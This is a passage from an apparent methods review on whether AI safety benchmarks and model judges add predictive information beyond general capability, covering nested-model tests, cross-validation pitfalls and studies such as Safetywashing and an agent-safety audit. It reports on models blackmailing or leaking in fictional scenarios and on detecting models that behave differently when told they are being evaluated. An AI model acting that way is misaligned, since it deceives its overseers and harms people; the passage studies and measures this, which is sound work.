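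### DeLong's test and the Clark–West correction

Held-out data removes the inflation, but nested models cause another problem. As the training sample grows, the estimated weight on a useless metric approaches zero, and the forecasts with and without it become identical. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) explains that the difference between their squared errors and the variance of that difference then both shrink to zero, so their ratio need not follow the normal distribution that standard tests assume. DeLong's test has the same problem if an evaluator uses it to decide whether a metric contains any information, rather than to compare two finished formulas.

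In a finite sample, the comparison is also biased against the metric. If the metric is useless, the larger model should do slightly worse on unseen cases, for the reasons in the formula above. A mean gain of exactly zero is therefore mild evidence that the metric contains information. Clark and West (2007), in *Approximately normal tests for equal predictive accuracy in nested models*, correct for this by adding back an estimate of the noise that the extra weight introduces. With y for the outcome, ŷ_B for the baseline forecast and ŷ_BS for the forecast that also uses the metric, the adjusted gain for one case is:

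(y − ŷ_B)² − (y − ŷ_BS)² + (ŷ_B − ŷ_BS)²

In the earlier example, the first model's two forecasts differ by 3, so its gain rises by 3² = 9, from 27 to 36. The second model's forecasts differ by 4, so its gain rises by 4² = 16, from −8 to 8. The mean gain rises from 9.5 to 22.

Expanding the squares gives a simpler expression, 2 × (y − ŷ_B) × (ŷ_BS − ŷ_B), which is twice the baseline's error multiplied by the change that the metric made to the forecast. The expression is positive whenever the metric moved the forecast in the right direction, even if the forecast overshot, as with the second model, where the true value was 20 and the forecast went from 19 to 23.

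To run the test, the evaluator divides the mean adjusted gain by its standard error and compares the result with 1.645, the one-sided 5% threshold from the normal distribution. The normal distribution is only an approximation here, as Clark and West say in the working-paper version. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (Pitarakis, 2020) offers another way to avoid the vanishing variance, using a statistic whose distribution does become normal in large samples.

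The evaluator should report both the adjusted and unadjusted gains. A significant adjusted gain is evidence that the metric contains information, but only the unadjusted gain shows whether the metric improved the forecasts. If the adjusted gain is positive and the unadjusted gain is negative, this suggests that the metric might help if the evaluator had more models to fit it on.

### Dependent folds and dependent cases

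Economists developed both corrections for forecasts of successive periods. Applying them to cross-validated predictions does not remove the dependence between folds. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their cases, and each case that tests one pair of predictors helps to train the other nine pairs. Researchers often run a paired t-test on the ten differences as if they came from independent experiments.

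Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined 210 studies from high-impact journals that had tested differences between cross-validated predictors. In 204 of them, the test ignored the dependence between folds. To measure the effect, they simulated pairs of predictors with equal expected accuracy across 420 scenarios. The t-test and a similar rank test gave false positives about 19% of the time with one round of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% with 30 rounds. More rounds push the rate towards 100%, because these tests treat every repetition as new data.

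Ordinary cross-validation data do not allow a simple correction, because the spread of the ten differences reflects both their true variance and the correlation between folds, and the evaluator cannot separate the two. If the correlation is 0.3, the usual formula gives a standard error less than half as large as the true one. Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP, which repeatedly splits the data in half to obtain pairs of independent results. The test uses these pairs to estimate the variance and the correlation separately.

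Running DeLong's test on the pooled held-out predictions is no safer. On one dataset, this gave false positives 21% of the time with a single round of cross-validation and 77% of the time with repeated rounds. Garcia and colleagues used such a test for I-309, so their p-value of 0.0018 is probably too small. They also found a median p-value of 0.0011 over 200 random divisions into folds, which shows only that the result did not depend on one lucky division. The gain of 0.11 in AUC is still large and is better evidence than the p-value.

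The cases may also be related. Suppose one developer filters harmful requests before they reach any of its five models. If four of those models are in the training folds, a flexible predictor can identify the developer from its typical refusal score and forecast the fifth model accurately. This shortcut would not help with a new developer. An evaluator who wants to claim that a metric works for new developers should therefore hold out every model from the developers used for testing. If she claims only that it works for a known developer's next release, she can train on that developer's earlier models and test on later ones.

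The same reasoning applies to runs of AI agents, which may be clustered by task or codebase. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, repeats runs on the same task and clusters them by code repository. Two tasks from one repository share code and conventions, so training on one and testing on the other would make the test too easy.

The interval around the gain must also account for the clusters. In a cluster bootstrap, the evaluator draws 12 developers at random with replacement from her 12, keeps all the models of each developer she draws, and refits both regressions. Each resample leaves out about four developers on average, and she can use their models as test cases. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the gain varies with the developers in the sample.

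If she instead resamples a stored list of prediction errors, she treats the fitted weights as fixed, and the interval will usually be too narrow. If she runs cross-validation inside each bootstrap sample, she has to keep copies of the same developer in the same fold, or the procedure will test on models it has already fitted. Even a correct bootstrap is rough with only 12 developers, because one unusual developer can change the result a lot.

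The right cluster to resample is sometimes a test item. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how language-model judges respond to different kinds of edits. They resampled the base items, which keeps the edited versions of each item together.

### Shuffled metrics and synthetic metrics

An evaluator can check her whole procedure by running it on a metric she knows is useless. A permutation test does this many times by shuffling the data. In a simple example, *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) uses one to compare coding agents that had different values in their instructions. Its p-value is the share of 10,000 random relabellings in which the groups differed at least as much as in the real data. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does assume that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that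 if the values made no difference, any assignment of labels to runs would have been equally likely.

More capable models tend to have higher refusal scores, so the scores are not exchangeable across all 60 models. Shuffling them freely would destroy their correlation with capability as well as with the deployment record. The evaluator could instead shuffle scores only among models of similar capability. With a linear predictor, she could also predict each score from the baseline, shuffle the residuals and add them back to the predicted scores. Shuffling within each developer preserves differences between developers, but the test then detects only information that distinguishes models from the same developer.

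She should rerun the full cross-validation after each shuffle, including any selection and tuning, and compare the real gain with the shuffled ones. With 60 models and one covariate, the shuffled metrics should raise squared error by about 2% on average. If they lower it on average instead, information about the held-out models is probably leaking into the fitting.

Wang and Sharma used a related check, which they call a permutation placebo. They compared the results from a language model's assignment of survey questions to concepts with those from random assignments of equal complexity.

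Shuffling shows how often the procedure finds a gain that isn't there. To find out how often the procedure misses a real gain, the evaluator can create a synthetic metric of known strength. She predicts the deployment records from the baseline, takes the residuals, and scales them to a variance of 1. For a partial correlation of 0.3, she multiplies the residuals by 0.3 and adds random noise unrelated to the baseline, multiplied by √(1 − 0.3²), about 0.95. She then runs the synthetic metric through the same procedure as the real one, and repeats this with fresh noise several hundred times.

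If her procedure detects the synthetic metric in only 40% of runs, its failure to detect the refusal score is weak evidence that the score adds no incremental value. The noise in the synthetic metric should have the same developer-level clustering as the real scores, because otherwise the check will make the procedure look more sensitive than it is. She builds the synthetic metric from the outcomes, so she can use it only to test the procedure.

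### How many models are needed

A standard approximation gives the number of independent models needed to detect a partial correlation r with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test. With k baseline covariates, it is:

n = (2.80 / artanh r)² + k + 3

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, converts a correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is nearly constant. For r = 0.3, artanh r is 0.31 and the first term is about 82, so with one covariate the evaluator needs about 86 models.

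| Models | Partial correlation at which a metric starts to lower expected error | Partial correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 86 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 900 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

At every sample size, a metric can improve predictions even when its partial correlation is much too small for the evaluator to detect reliably. With 60 models, a partial correlation of 0.25 would lower the expected error by about 5%, but she would probably miss it. Detecting the original refusal benchmark's partial correlation of 0.09 would take about 900 models. These figures are for a test of the coefficient, and tests on held-out predictions usually have less power.

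They also assume independent models. Suppose 12 developers contribute five models each, and that models from the same developer share half of the variation left in both the refusal score and the deployment record after adjusting for capability. The variance of the estimated weight is then larger by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2. The 60 models provide about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the power to detect a partial correlation of 0.3 falls from 64% to about 35%.

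Testing many metrics at once increases the required sample size further. Garcia and colleagues estimated that detecting the effect they observed for I-309 with 80% power would take about 133 people if it were the only marker tested, and about 249 after correcting for all 18 markers. Both estimates may be too low, because they are based on the largest of 18 effects observed in the same data.

### An example with translated benchmarks

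Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, applied an incremental test to 29 language models. Developers often measure a model's ability in a smaller language by machine-translating MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Thellmann and colleagues tested whether the translated score predicts results on exams and quizzes written in the language itself. Their baseline was the logarithm of the model's size and its score on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test in the same language. They made seven comparisons in five Nordic and Baltic languages, of which these four show the range:

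| Target | Rank agreement with translated MMLU | Baseline R² | ΔR² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish entrance and licensing exams) | 0.89 | 0.856 | 0.128 | < 10⁻¹³ |
| DanishCitizenTest (citizenship and residence exams) | 0.82 | 0.951 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| INCLUDE-ET (Estonian exam questions) | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.059 | 0.002 |
| SwedishFacts (open-ended questions about Sweden) | 0.51 | 0.353 | 0.035 | 0.242 |

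Rank agreement here is Kendall's τ, roughly the share of model pairs that the two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The Danish test has higher rank agreement with translated MMLU than the Estonian test does, but translated MMLU adds far less to the Danish baseline, which already explains 95% of the variance, than to the Estonian one. SwedishFacts has a larger ΔR² than the Danish test but a much weaker statistical test result, because its baseline leaves far more variance unexplained.

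The p-values come from nested F-tests, which compare the reduction in unexplained variance with the reduction a useless predictor would produce by chance. Thellmann and colleagues also resampled the 29 models 5,000 times, refitting both regressions each time, and repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out a different model family each time. The translated score stayed significant in all 17 refits for Skolprov, in 16 for INCLUDE-ET, in 14 for the Danish test and in none for SwedishFacts. The Danish result was no longer significant when any one of the Cohere, Llama or Qwen families was left out.

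These checks show whether the association depends on one model family. They do not test held-out prediction, because after leaving out a family, Thellmann and colleagues re-estimated the coefficient on the other models but did not predict the omitted family's results. They rightly do not treat an interval for ΔR² above zero as evidence of a gain, since in-sample ΔR² can never be negative. They also resampled models one at a time, which treats members of a family as independent.

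The expected-error formula roughly estimates what a held-out test would find. Once the reported partial correlations are corrected for overfitting, translated MMLU should lower the squared error for a new model by about 88% for Skolprov and 11% for the Danish test, and raise it by about 2% for SwedishFacts. These estimates assume linear relationships, normally distributed predictors and a new model from the same mixture of families. A forecast for an unfamiliar family could be much worse. Thellmann and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers can run the held-out test.

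### What a null result supports

The partial correlation for SwedishFacts is 0.23, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.56, so the data are compatible with the translated score adding nothing or adding a great deal. With 29 models and two covariates, the study had 80% power only for partial correlations above about 0.52.

The result also depends on the baseline. When Thellmann and colleagues added each model's score on the English version of the questions, the p-value fell to 0.092, and the bootstrap interval for the coefficient no longer included zero. They describe this as weak mixed evidence. Because SwedishFacts is their only open-ended test, they cannot tell whether the weak relationship comes from its Swedish content or its format.

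The evaluator in the running example can do better by starting from the smallest gain that would matter to her. She declared this to be a 5% reduction in squared error relative to an operational baseline of three covariates. With 60 training models, a metric needs a partial correlation of about 0.26 to achieve that reduction. Even if the models were independent, a coefficient test would detect such a metric only half the time, and she would need about 120 models for 80% power. A non-significant coefficient would therefore be weak evidence that the refusal score falls short of the 5% reduction.

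The interval for the held-out gain is more informative. Suppose adding the refusal score raises squared error by 1% on the new models. If the 95% interval runs from a 9% increase to a 7% reduction, she has not ruled out a worthwhile gain and should call the result inconclusive. If it runs from a 4% increase to a 2% reduction, she can say that the score does not reduce squared error by 5% when added to those three covariates in a linear forecast fitted to 60 models and applied to models like the ones she tested. That would justify dropping the benchmark from the forecast, but it would not show that the benchmark measures only capability. A longer version of the benchmark, a larger training sample or a predictor with interactions might still reveal a gain.

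## Do safety benchmarks add information beyond general capability?

In 2024, researchers began to measure how much real safety benchmarks overlap with general capability. Later studies have used outcomes from outside the benchmarks, larger sets of models, or answers to individual questions, but rarely more than one of these.

### The 2024 study of safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked which safety benchmarks a developer could score better on just by making a model more capable. Safetywashing is their word for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

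They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as school mathematics, medical exams and common sense. They put every benchmark on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is a model's capabilities score, and it accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the benchmark results. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, with every safety score oriented so that higher is safer. These seven results show the range:

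| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get round refusal training | −0.31 |
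| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer a user favours | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge that would help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability and to the computing power used in training. For comparison, they note that the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. This comparison makes the safety benchmarks look a little too closely tied to capability, because they were correlated with a composite, which is less noisy than any single test and so correlates more highly with other measures. The average squared correlation between the 12 capability benchmarks and their composite is 0.708, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84. Even by that stricter standard, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench look much like ordinary capability benchmarks.

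The lower figures are harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low, but with 26 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.7.

They also warn that a low correlation with capability is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality. This caveat matters because they recommend designing benchmarks that do not correlate with capability. A designer could meet that recommendation by asking fewer and vaguer questions, which would make the scores noisier and so lower their correlation with any other measure.

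A high correlation with capability also doesn't show whether a safety benchmark adds information. TruthfulQA's correlation is 0.81, so capability accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in TruthfulQA ranks. The remaining third may be noise or useful information about truthfulness, and Ren and colleagues had no target outcome they could use to find out.

The sign of a benchmark's correlation with capability matters for safetywashing, but not for how much the benchmark's information overlaps with capability scores. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP unlikely to mislead, because a developer can't raise the score by making a model more capable. But an evaluator who knows a model's capability can predict its WMDP score at least as accurately as its ETHICS score.

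Whether a calibration metric adds information beyond general capability can depend entirely on the scoring rule. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score on MMLU correlated with accuracy at 0.96, whereas the root-mean-square calibration error correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right, and the second term dominates when evaluators compare different models.

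### Do the correlations describe the benchmarks or the models?

Critics of the study objected that its correlations describe how developers have trained models so far. The most capable models are usually the newest, and developers may have given them more safety training. In that case a safety benchmark would correlate with capability even if capability itself had no effect on the score. If developers began removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, WMDP's correlation could turn positive without any change to its questions. Someone with a stake in the result could also lower a benchmark's correlation by including more models with special safety training.

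One author agreed that the correlations are not evidence of a causal or intrinsic link, and that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. The author defended them as a practical first step towards identifying which safety problems will persist as models improve, and thought the method made most sense among models trained in similar ways. The paper recommends reassessing benchmarks as training techniques change.

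Later data give the objection some support. For each developer, Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between models' capability and their avoidance of blackmail and leaks. It was 0.59 across eight OpenAI models and 0.71 across five from Anthropic, but −0.90 across five Qwen models and −1.00 across four from Mistral. Comparing only similar models leaves small groups, in which correlations can be extreme by chance. No developer in this sample had enough models for a reliable estimate.

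For forecasting, the cause of the overlap matters only if training methods change, in which case the evaluator has to measure it again.

### An audit with outside outcomes

The July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues went a step further by adding outcomes that did not come from the benchmarks under test. It covered up to 22 models from nine developers, released in 2024 and 2025, and four benchmarks for AI agents:

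- R-Judge asks a model to label records of other agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent ignores instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads.
- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks with several steps.
- AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models have results, too few to analyse.

The capability composite averaged standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ren and colleagues had counted GPQA among the safety benchmarks because researchers use it in experiments on supervising very capable models, but it correlated with their capabilities score at 0.78. The three outside variables were success at 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in 100 fictional decisions, and safe responses to 50 forbidden requests under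 three jailbreak templates.

The top row below gives capability's raw rank correlations with these outcomes. The other rows give partial rank correlations, which adjust for capability.

| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability composite (raw) | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge, share of safe records labelled safe | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
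| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | **0.72** |

Only one of the adjusted correlations, the 0.72, is statistically significant. Its 95% interval, computed by resampling developers, runs from 0.17 to 0.97. The correlation was still 0.67 when another language model regraded AgentHarm for refusals instead of task completion.

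This correlation mainly shows that two tests of similar behaviour agree, because AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both score compliance with harmful requests, which is the last form of contamination described earlier. It also leaves out two models that produced no usable AgentHarm results. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would fall to 0.46 and the interval would include zero.

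The adjustment for capability was also a weak test in this case, because capability correlated with jailbreak safety at only 0.08. The product that the partial-correlation formula subtracts therefore can't exceed 0.08. For the same reason, noise in the composite is unlikely to explain the result. AgentHarm does seem to add information about jailbreak safety to what MMLU and GPQA provide, but those two tests provide very little.

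### Why the result for task success is easy to misread

A good safety benchmark should have an adjusted association with task success near zero. Once capability is accounted for, there is no obvious reason why a test of whether an agent ignores hidden instructions should predict how well it handles retail customers. If it did, an evaluator should suspect that the benchmark measures some skill, such as using tools, that MMLU and GPQA miss. Wang and colleagues therefore treat this column as a check of discriminant validity. A value near zero in it doesn't prove that safety benchmarks add nothing to capability, because task success is not what they are meant to predict.

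The estimates in this column are also too imprecise to establish discriminant validity. The interval for AgentHarm runs from −0.79 to 0.23, and the one for InjecAgent from −0.28 to 0.62. With 18 models, the audit had 80% power only to detect correlations of about 0.62 or stronger, which is close to the threshold given by the earlier power formula.

Avoiding blackmail and leaks is a more informative target because the benchmarks do not directly test it. The adjusted correlations for the main version of each benchmark are positive (0.37, 0.28 and 0.13), but none is significant. The power to detect a true correlation of 0.4 was only about 35%. When Wang and colleagues tested R-Judge on more models, its adjusted correlation fell from 0.41 across 18 models to 0.23 across 25. They had decided beforehand to stop pursuing R-Judge if the correlation fell below 0.30.

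### Outside variables are not unseen models

Wang and colleagues describe their three outcomes as "held-out", meaning that the outcomes come from outside the four benchmarks. Readers used to machine learning may think the term means that they tested predictions on models left out of the fitting, but they computed every correlation on the same models they had used for the adjustment. The table therefore contains adjusted associations, not incremental value.

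The expected-error formula from the last section gives a rough estimate of what a test on new models would find. The estimate treats the rank correlations as ordinary correlations, corrects them for overfitting and assumes the models are independent. Adding AgentHarm to the composite would lower the squared error in forecasting jailbreak safety by about 45%. For blackmail and leaks, adding the share of safe R-Judge records that a model labels safe would lower the squared error by about 3%. Adding InjecAgent would raise it by about 3%, and adding AgentHarm would raise it by more than 10%.

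General capability leaves much of the variation in safety behavior unexplained. Three models with similar composite capability scores avoided blackmail and leaks at very different rates: 99% for o3-mini, 70% for Grok-4.3 and 19% for DeepSeek-V3. Among 33 models from seven developers, Wang and colleagues found large differences between developers even after adjusting for capability. An evaluator can easily look up a model's developer, so she should check whether a benchmark adds information beyond that. The audit did not test this, and its roughly 20 models from nine developers would be too few.

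### Small samples and scoring rules

Across the 18 models in the audit, the R-Judge score for recognising safe records and the AgentHarm score were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Earlier in the audit, with seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which suggested that the models that best avoided false alarms were also the most willing to carry out harmful tasks.

Wang and colleagues then repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random. In a quarter of the draws, the correlation was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5, which is about how often that happens with seven models and two unrelated scores. The correlation across all 18 models is also unstable. It ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 when they left out each developer's models in turn.

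As with the Brier score, whether R-Judge appears to measure capability depends on the choice of metric. The benchmark's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while the share of safe records that a model labels safe, computed from the same verdicts, correlated with MMLU at 0.16.

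F1 can also give a high score to a model that labels every record unsafe. That score is 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge, π is 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The evaluator's declaration should therefore include the scoring rule as well as the benchmark's name.

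### Fifty-six benchmarks compared with one another

Desai and colleagues, whose rankings of 53 models came up earlier, compared benchmarks with one another rather than with a single capability score. They began with 17 capability benchmarks on four subjects and 39 safety benchmarks on seven subjects, then dropped four benchmarks on which the leading models barely differed from the median model and four whose results depended too much on the answer format.

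Capability benchmarks mostly correlated well with one another, often as strongly across subjects as within them. Safety benchmarks were far less consistent. Among benchmarks on refusal, on bias or on detecting unsafe content, correlations within a subject were often near or below zero. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, and also for WMDP.

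BBQ-accuracy, a score that developers often report as their only measure of bias, can also reflect how well a model reasons. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues found that BBQ-accuracy correlated more strongly, on average, with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. In the same comparison, OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, correlated more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any capability subject, by at least 0.52.

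They also repeated their analyses separately on models released before and after October 2024 and found similar results. This is some evidence that such patterns are not limited to one generation of models, although a year and a half of later releases could still differ.

Desai and colleagues test convergent and discriminant validity. They hold out 20% of all model-question pairs, but every model also appears in the training data, so the comparison shows how well a model's answers to some questions predict its answers to others. They acknowledge that they did not adjust for general capability, so two safety benchmarks may agree only because both track it. They suggest removing the first principal component from every benchmark and repeating the analysis, which would combine their approach with that of Ren and colleagues.

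### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

A benchmark's total score can combine several behaviours that relate differently to capability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this happens in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, using results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford researchers. The average pass rate on HarmBench was 67%. On the leaderboard's three other sets of harmful prompts, it was between 92% and 94%, which left few differences between models to study.

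Their main tool was item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates an ability θ for each model, along with a difficulty b and a discrimination a for each question. The probability that the model passes is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If the discrimination is 2, a model one unit more able passes 88% of the time and a model one unit less able 12%. When a benchmark measures several things, each model gets several abilities.

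Stewart and colleagues fitted these models to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest. The best version with one ability had an average log score of −0.322. A version with three abilities scored −0.258, which raised the typical probability given to the actual outcome from about 0.72 to 0.77. Its three abilities were for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A version with seven abilities, one for each subject in HarmBench, was only slightly better, at −0.255.

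Much of the difference involves copyright. Ability on copyright questions correlated with ability on direct requests at only 0.45, compared with 0.79 between direct and contextual requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing copyrighted text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, and much less on whether the model classifies the request as harmful. Without the copyright questions, adding a second ability still improved the log score, but only from −0.293 to −0.278.

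They also looked for questions that OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal estimated ability passed at different rates. They found 13 when they matched models on the total score, but only one when they matched on the three separate abilities. One would expect this if the total mixes different behaviours. However, matching on the separate abilities could also hide real differences between the developers, and the comparison involved only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models.

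The audit has no measure of capability and no outside outcome, so it tests what the score means rather than its incremental value. But it affects how an evaluator should test for incremental value. If she adds the HarmBench total to her forecast, every question gets the same weight. Suppose more capable models refuse dangerous requests more often but also memorise more text. These tendencies would partly cancel in the total, and she might wrongly conclude that HarmBench is unrelated to capability or adds nothing to her forecast. She could enter separate scores for the two kinds of question, but she would then have to estimate another weight.

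### Item response theory across several benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the largest item-response study so far, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They gave 192 models eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 questions in all, and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data, looking for a few underlying traits that could account for the correlations between benchmarks.

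A single trait fitted badly and explained 47% of the variance in abilities, while three traits explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they caution that the names only summarise which benchmarks go together, and that it isn't clear from the data whether there are two traits or three. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01) but correlated with contextual harm at 0.65.

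HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. A new refusal benchmark could therefore add information beyond capability and still be redundant with an existing one, so anyone proposing one should include an existing refusal benchmark in the baseline along with capability. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, correlated with these two at about −0.7. An average of all eight benchmarks would count refusal several times and then partly offset it with OR-Bench-Hard.

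Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not adjust for capability, so their three traits could overlap with it to different degrees. Truthfulness is the most likely to overlap, because TruthfulQA helps define that trait and the benchmark's multiple-choice version correlated with capability at 0.81 in the 2024 study. The new study scored written answers instead, which may have changed the correlation.

### Shorter tests and response patterns

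Item response theory also helps evaluators choose questions. A question is most informative for a model that has about an even chance of passing it, especially if the question has high discrimination. An adaptive test estimates a model's ability after each answer and picks the next question accordingly. With about ten questions chosen this way, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues closely matched the rankings from the full HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

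Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found similar reductions in test length on six safety benchmarks, using 29 to 82 models for each. Wherever a short test could reach a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full benchmark, it used at least 80% fewer questions.

Both groups tested their short versions on models they had left out of the fitting, whereas Wang and colleagues did not test their adjusted correlations this way. But both groups were predicting the full benchmark's own result, so their studies show only that an evaluator can get nearly the same score for less money. If the full benchmark adds no information beyond general capability, the short version won't either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues in effect concede this when they say that a shorter test is no evidence that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

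The pattern of answers may be more useful than the savings, because it contains information that the total score discards. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models, on either all or some of the questions, that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They then calculated how improbable each model's pattern of answers was, given its estimated ability. By this measure, a model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones looks suspicious even if its total score is ordinary.

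With the threshold set to flag 10% of normal models, this check caught at least 80% of the runs in which models were cautious only on some questions. It caught only 35% of the runs in which they were cautious on every question, because such a model looks like an ordinary one with a stricter refusal policy. Comparing a model's ability with an earlier estimate of it caught 84% of these uniformly cautious runs.

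These results are for models that followed an instruction to behave differently. A model that had learned to hide the change might be harder to detect. An evaluator who has the individual answers could still add this measure to her forecast as a separate metric and test whether it improves on the total alone.

### The test that is still missing

The designs differ in three respects that determine which claim each study can support:

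| Study | Capability in the baseline? | Outcome from outside the benchmarks? | Unseen models? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Raw association between metric and baseline |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, three | No | Adjusted association |
| Desai and colleagues | No | No | No, only unseen answers | Convergent and discriminant validity |
| Stewart and colleagues | No | No | No, only unseen answers | Whether one total reflects one behaviour |
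| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | No | No | Yes, for short tests | Overlap among benchmarks; recovery of the full score |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Recovery of the full score |

None of these studies tests incremental value, which requires all three features at once. The easiest way to test it would be to build on existing data. Wang and colleagues have capability scores and results on blackmail and leaks for 40 models. A researcher could give those models short refusal tests, then check whether the refusal scores improve on capability scores alone in predicting blackmail and leaks for models from developers left out of the fitting. If the 40 models were independent, the study would have 80% power to detect a partial correlation of about 0.44.

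Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have complete responses to all eight benchmarks from 169 models, enough to detect a partial correlation of about 0.21 if the models were independent. A researcher would need to add capability scores, many of which are public, and an outcome measured outside the benchmarks. The best outcome measure would be a record of each model's behaviour in deployment, but usually only the company that runs a model has the data to produce one.

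## What model judges and activation probes add to simpler signals

Yan and colleagues collected 1,255 runs of AI coding agents and measured how much a model judge's ratings improved forecasts of an outside outcome over a baseline, using code repositories left out of the fitting. Safety benchmarks still lack this kind of test. The unit of analysis is one run rather than one model, which makes a large sample feasible, although runs on the same task form a cluster.

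### A target that neither agent nor judge could see

The agents had to write a regression test, a short program that fails while a particular bug is present and passes once it is fixed. Each agent received the buggy code, a description of the bug, and tools for reading files and trying out a draft, and could take up to 14 actions. The 158 tasks came from seven Python repositories. The agents were three versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (4B, 8B and 14B).

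Yan and colleagues first ran each submitted test on the buggy code, which any developer could do. This gave the visible outcome: 722 tests ran and failed, as they should, 186 ran without failing, 232 did not run, and in 115 runs the agent submitted nothing. To compute the target, they then applied the real fix, which the agents never saw and the judges did not see in the main experiment. A test counted as good only if it passed twice after the fix and still failed after an unrelated change to the code. Only 208 runs (16.6%) produced a good test. All of those tests had failed on the buggy code, but so had 514 bad ones, so the visible outcome leaves a lot of uncertainty about whether a test is good.

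Each judge received a record of the run and gave five ratings from 1 to 5, including one for how specific the test was to the bug. The metric is the average of the five. The operational baseline contained the visible outcome and the run's token count, number of turns and running time. Yan and colleagues forecast the target in each repository using logistic regressions fitted to the other six, with and without the judge's ratings.

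### Raw and incremental results for five judges

All five judges in the main experiment were Qwen3 models, and one reasoned before giving its ratings. The intervals come from a bootstrap that refits both regressions on each resample.

| Judge | AUC alone | Gain in AUC over outcome and cost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.642 | 0.014 (−0.011 to 0.050) |
| 8B | 0.676 | 0.020 (−0.014 to 0.060) |
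| 14B | 0.665 | 0.023 (−0.006 to 0.065) |
| 14B with reasoning | 0.700 | 0.018 (−0.012 to 0.057) |
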